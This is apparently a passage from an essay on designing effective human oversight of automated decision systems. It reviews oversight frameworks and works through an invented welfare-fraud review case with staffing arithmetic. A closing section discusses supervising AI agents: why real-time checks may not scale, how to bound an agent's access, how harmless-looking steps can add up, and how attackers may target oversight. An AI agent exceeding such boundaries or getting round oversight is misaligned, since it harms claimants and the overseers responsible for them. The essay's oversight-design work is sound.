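Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a more general test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. In their view, a person is an effective overseer if and only if she meets the four conditions that Faas and colleagues borrowed: the power to intervene (*causal power*), enough knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive to the work.

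An overseer must have real causal power over the system. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or acting in a workplace that ignores the overseer by default. Colleen Taylor could write to her supervisor about Robodebt, but this gave her no causal power over the scheme.

They also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the result. If so, an employer that says its reviewer was not to blame for an avoidable error, because she had no means of preventing it, cannot consistently claim that its oversight was effective. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which a drone crashed. Participants who had been given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than the others and saw a weaker connection between their own actions and the crash. The experiment shows how people judged their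 responsibility, but not whether a real choice would have prevented more crashes.

The four conditions from Sterz and colleagues make a good checklist but give no quantities. Acquiring "sufficient" knowledge of one file may take two minutes or two hours, so an employer has to measure how long a review takes. The conditions also don't list discretion separately. A reviewer might be alert and have a working override button, but be told never to use it for a certain kind of claim. Sterz and colleagues could count this as a lack of self-control, since they require her to be free in her actions. A job designer should still list discretion separately, because restoring it requires rewriting the instructions, while a tired reviewer needs a shorter shift.

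### Watching cases and watching the system

One reviewer cannot handle all the oversight, because some errors appear only when someone compares many cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate the *task layer* (the work, the software and its users) from the *oversight layer*, which monitors and corrects the task layer. They divide oversight into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the software's overall performance, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts.

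In one hiring example, software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant. A poor recording causes transcription errors, especially if the applicant's first language is not English, and the errors can lower the score. The hiring manager gets a warning about the recording and can ignore that applicant's score. A technician compares scores between groups of applicants and can switch the scoring off. The manager is unlikely to detect a group difference from single interviews, and the technician cannot tell from averages which applicant should be reconsidered.

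The hiring manager in the same example must both oversee the scores and fill posts quickly, and better software would not remove the conflict between these duties. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that errors may go unnoticed because there are many applicants and little time. In their air traffic control example, by contrast, supervisors monitor the workload of the controllers, who are the overseers, and can split a crowded sector of airspace between two people.

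Gaube and colleagues also say that having information requires three things. A relevant sign must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. A warning might be missing from her screen, hidden among forty others, or so common that she takes it for a routine fault. More data would help only in the first case and would probably make the second worse.

The framework came out of a 2025 seminar, and its developers tried it by documenting oversight in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The framework provides a good set of questions, but nobody has yet tested whether organisations that use it make fewer mistakes.

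### Making the work worth doing

A reviewer can have all the necessary powers and still find the job so dull or confusing that she does it badly. Faas and colleagues studied this in workshops on automated grading, with twelve students and researchers who had marked tests before. They worked in four groups, each of which met twice for two hours. Participants first checked the software's marks and discussed what they had needed, then designed a better interface on paper.

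Participants wanted a clear role, an understanding of the software, a meaningful contribution and contact with other people. Several had slipped back into marking every answer because the page looked like an ordinary exam, so two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting single answers, and one separated finding errors from correcting them. Participants also wanted to sort answers so that they could start with the ones the software was least certain about, or with students who had narrowly failed.

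Participants found some errors more pleasant to look for than others. One felt bad about taking marks away from students, while another enjoyed looking for students who had failed unfairly. This is a reason to give reviewers meaningful cases, but also to check the unappealing ones, because a fraud reviewer who enjoys clearing innocent people might overlook a false claim.

Faas and colleagues combined the results with SMART, a model in which good work is stimulating, gives a sense of mastery, allows autonomy, connects people and makes tolerable demands. They derived twelve design considerations, which they warn can conflict. For example, a counter of unchecked answers gives people feedback but may also push them back into checking everything.

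Some participants preferred to ask the software to mark an answer again instead of changing the mark themselves, because this kept their role distinct. But a reviewer who can only ask for another attempt cannot correct the mark if the software repeats its mistake. The participants were 20 to 32 years old, had little experience of automated grading and did the task only briefly. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether the new interfaces helped anyone catch more errors, so an employer should test the ideas before relying on them.

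Herrmann began with published guidelines instead of users. He searched for work on "human-centered artificial intelligence", a label for AI design that puts human needs and values first, narrowed 795 papers to 13, and added five from their reference lists. He grouped the 44 recommendations he found under eight headings, such as transparency and fairness, and compared them with eight sociotechnical principles.

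The AI guidelines differed in relying too much on features of the software. If a reviewer doesn't understand an output, an explanation on the screen may help, but she should also be able to ask a data analyst. Herrmann prefers partial interruptions partly for safety, because a complete stop can be dangerous if some of the people involved don't know about it. This is a useful correction to the AI Act's emphasis on a stop button.

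Herrmann also criticises sociotechnical theory for paying too little attention to fairness towards people outside the workplace. This omission is serious here because much of the harm from a badly organised benefits office falls on claimants, whereas the miners themselves suffered most from a badly organised coal face. Reviewers could design themselves a comfortable job that leaves claimants waiting for months. Herrmann's review compared recommendations, not results, so it cannot show which recommendations prevent errors.

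### Six hundred fraud flags a day

In an invented case, an agency pays a monthly rent supplement of €400. Its software flags 600 claims a day as possible fraud, and each flag stops the payment until a reviewer lifts it. Five reviewers each work seven hours a day, not counting breaks, so they have 2,100 minutes in total, or 3.5 minutes per claim.

A proper review takes 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to read the file and often telephone the claimant or an employer. At that rate the five reviewers can do 105 a day, and reviewing all 600 cases each day would take about 29 reviewers. If the five review each case properly, the queue grows by 495 people a day, and after 20 working days 9,900 people are waiting for their money.

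Better training would not close this gap. Even if it halved the time per review, the team could handle only 210 cases. Whether the AI Act would treat this software as high-risk depends on what it does, but the gap is the same either way.

The agency first lets payments on flagged claims continue until a reviewer decides to stop them. If she reaches a fraudulent claim a month late, the agency loses €400, some of which it may recover, whereas an honest tenant who misses that payment may fall behind with her rent. Understaffing also now costs the agency money, so it has a reason to hire. The agency could keep an automatic two-day hold for unusually large payments.

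It then traces the flags to their causes. In this example, 340 arise because two databases spell the same address differently, and the designers correct the matching rule. Another 200 arise from one month of unusual income, as with the hotel cleaner who covered for a sick colleague. The software now waits for the next month's figures, and 180 of these flags close because the income has returned to normal. A further 60 rest on stronger signs, such as several claims paid into one bank account. So reviewers receive 60 strong flags and 20 unresolved income flags a day.

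| Work | Cases a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review of a flag | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Second opinion before a payment stops | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| Random checks of claims nobody reviewed | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Meetings and feedback, 28 minutes per reviewer | | | 140 |
| Total | | | 2,100 |

This mix of flags is convenient, because if 300 of them had rested on strong signs, first reviews alone would have needed more than 14 people. The agency would then have to hire more staff, require stronger evidence before flagging a claim, or let the weaker flags lapse.

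The timetable is also tight, since one absence means 21 fewer reviews. A supervisor should monitor the workload, as in air traffic control, and any flag that waits longer than 30 days should lapse. Some fraud will get through as a result, but managers will see how much work they have left undone.

The reviewer opens the original claim, the payslips and earlier letters, and can phone the claimant and employer. She notes a provisional view before the software shows her why it flagged the claim and how often her colleagues have lifted flags raised by the same rule.

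The reviewer has no button for accepting a flag and must instead write the reason that the claimant will receive if she stops a payment. Lifting a flag is easier, so this design favours payment, just as a one-click "approve" would favour accepting the software's flags. The agency accepts the bias because wrongly stopping a payment does more harm than wrongly making one, but it has to check how much fraud gets through.

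A single reviewer can lift a flag with immediate effect, but stopping a payment requires a second reviewer. Managers may not penalise either reviewer for lifting flags in good faith.

Any two reviewers can also suspend a single flagging rule for up to three days while the rest of the system keeps running, but they need some idea of when to do so. If the agency expects half of a rule's flags to be mistaken, reviewers would have to lift 15 or more flags in a batch of 20 by chance only about 2% of the time, so that result justifies a closer look. But if they examine one batch for each of 30 rules, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 50%, which is another reason to keep suspensions short and easy to reverse.

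Every week, reviewers learn the results of appeals and fraud investigations in their own cases. Appeals reveal payments that the agency wrongly stopped but not payments it wrongly made, because recipients don't appeal those. Random checks help fill this gap. Half of them sample the 520 daily cases that used to raise flags but no longer reach a reviewer, and the rest sample claims that the software never flagged.

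The agency cannot conclude from a few weeks of these checks that its new rules are safe. At five a day, the team examines 100 of the diverted cases in a month. Even if it finds no mistakes, the true error rate could be almost 3%, which would be about 15 cases a day. After six months and 600 checks without a mistake, the highest plausible error rate falls to 0.5%, or about three cases a day.

**Who may change the system.** Reviewers can suspend a rule but cannot rewrite it alone, because they could reduce their own workload by making it flag too few cases. Proposed changes go to a group that includes reviewers, software designers, a lawyer and a representative of claimants. The designers have ten working days to answer a reviewer's report in writing. If they miss the deadline, the rule is suspended until they reply. Managers may add a new kind of flag only if they also provide one extra person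 for every 21 reviews a day it adds.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The whole file and the outcomes of her cases | Lift a flag, or act with a colleague to stop a payment or suspend a rule |
| Software designers | Lifted flags and appeals for each rule | Correct a rule with the group's agreement |
| Outside auditor | Results of the random checks, directly from reviewers | Keep a faulty rule switched off |
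| Managers | Caseload, waiting times and all of the above | Hire staff and propose new flags |

The auditor receives the results directly because the ombudsman who investigated Robodebt had to rely on the departments for information. The deadline for designers is meant to prevent what happened to Taylor, whose warnings reached nobody who would act on them. Neither safeguard guarantees a good decision, but there will be a record if someone ignores a warning.

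The agency should introduce the new job in a few offices first and keep pay and staffing the same in every office. Otherwise it won't be able to tell what caused any improvement, which was the weakness of the older field trials.

### Institutions or case reviewers?

Green would rely less on reviewers and more on institutions. He proposes requiring an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that staff can actually oversee it. The public could then examine the evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

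The fraud case largely supports him. Correcting one address rule eliminated 340 flags a day, more than three times as many as the five reviewers could have examined properly. When a rule is wrong, having people reverse its results one by one wastes effort and doesn't help claimants whose cases nobody reviews.

An institution that studies only average outcomes will not learn why one claimant, a cleaner, earned more in March. It also needs someone to tell it when a rule is failing, and reviewers who speak to claimants often find out first. Case review is therefore worth keeping where individual circumstances vary. Random checks of cases also give the institution evidence that doesn't depend on complaints. Where cases are nearly identical, most of the oversight budget should go into testing the rule.

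### Systems that review cannot make acceptable

Careful job design could make a bad system look respectable. According to Legal 500, EU law has barred employers from using emotion recognition at work since February 2025, with limited exceptions. Adding a human reviewer would not make a prohibited use lawful. Gaube and colleagues note that some scholars doubt whether human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons is ethically defensible.

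If the rent agency can neither reduce its flags nor pay for proper reviews, its software should not stop payments. The agency might still use the flags to decide whom to telephone. It should decide in advance when it will withdraw the software, for instance if reviewers lift more than 80% of the flags for three months in a row. Setting such a limit is much harder once managers have a budget and a reputation to defend.

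Even that test would detect only inaccuracy. In the Dutch childcare affair, officials could correctly identify a missing receipt and then demand that the family repay a whole year's benefit. A reviewer with plenty of time might apply such a rule without mistakes, but whether the agency should have the rule is a question for legislators and courts.

### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, choosing the steps itself. If an agent takes one action a second and a person needs 20 seconds to check each action, it would take 20 people to keep up with one agent. Gaube and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that real-time oversight, the main subject of their framework, may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents. Such systems may also need guardrails that engineers build in before anyone uses them.

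The job of overseeing an automated system could be modelled on boundary management, in which a supervisor leaves a group's internal work to the group. The rent agency could let a software agent collect documents and draft questions to claimants, but give it no access to the payment system. Reviewers would then examine the agent's results and any request to go beyond those limits, rather than each action it takes.

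The comparison has limits. The composite miners answered for their results, shared a pay note and worked under the same mine roof, so they had strong reasons to use their freedom well. An agency cannot count on anything comparable with software, so it must enforce the boundary with technical controls rather than instructions. It must also choose the boundary carefully, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something no reviewer would have approved. Gaube and colleagues warn that attackers may target the oversight arrangements themselves.

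Reviewers who only read an agent's summaries may also lose the skill to judge them. The agency could have each reviewer investigate a few claims a week without the agent, much as Bainbridge suggested plant operators run the process by hand for part of each shift.
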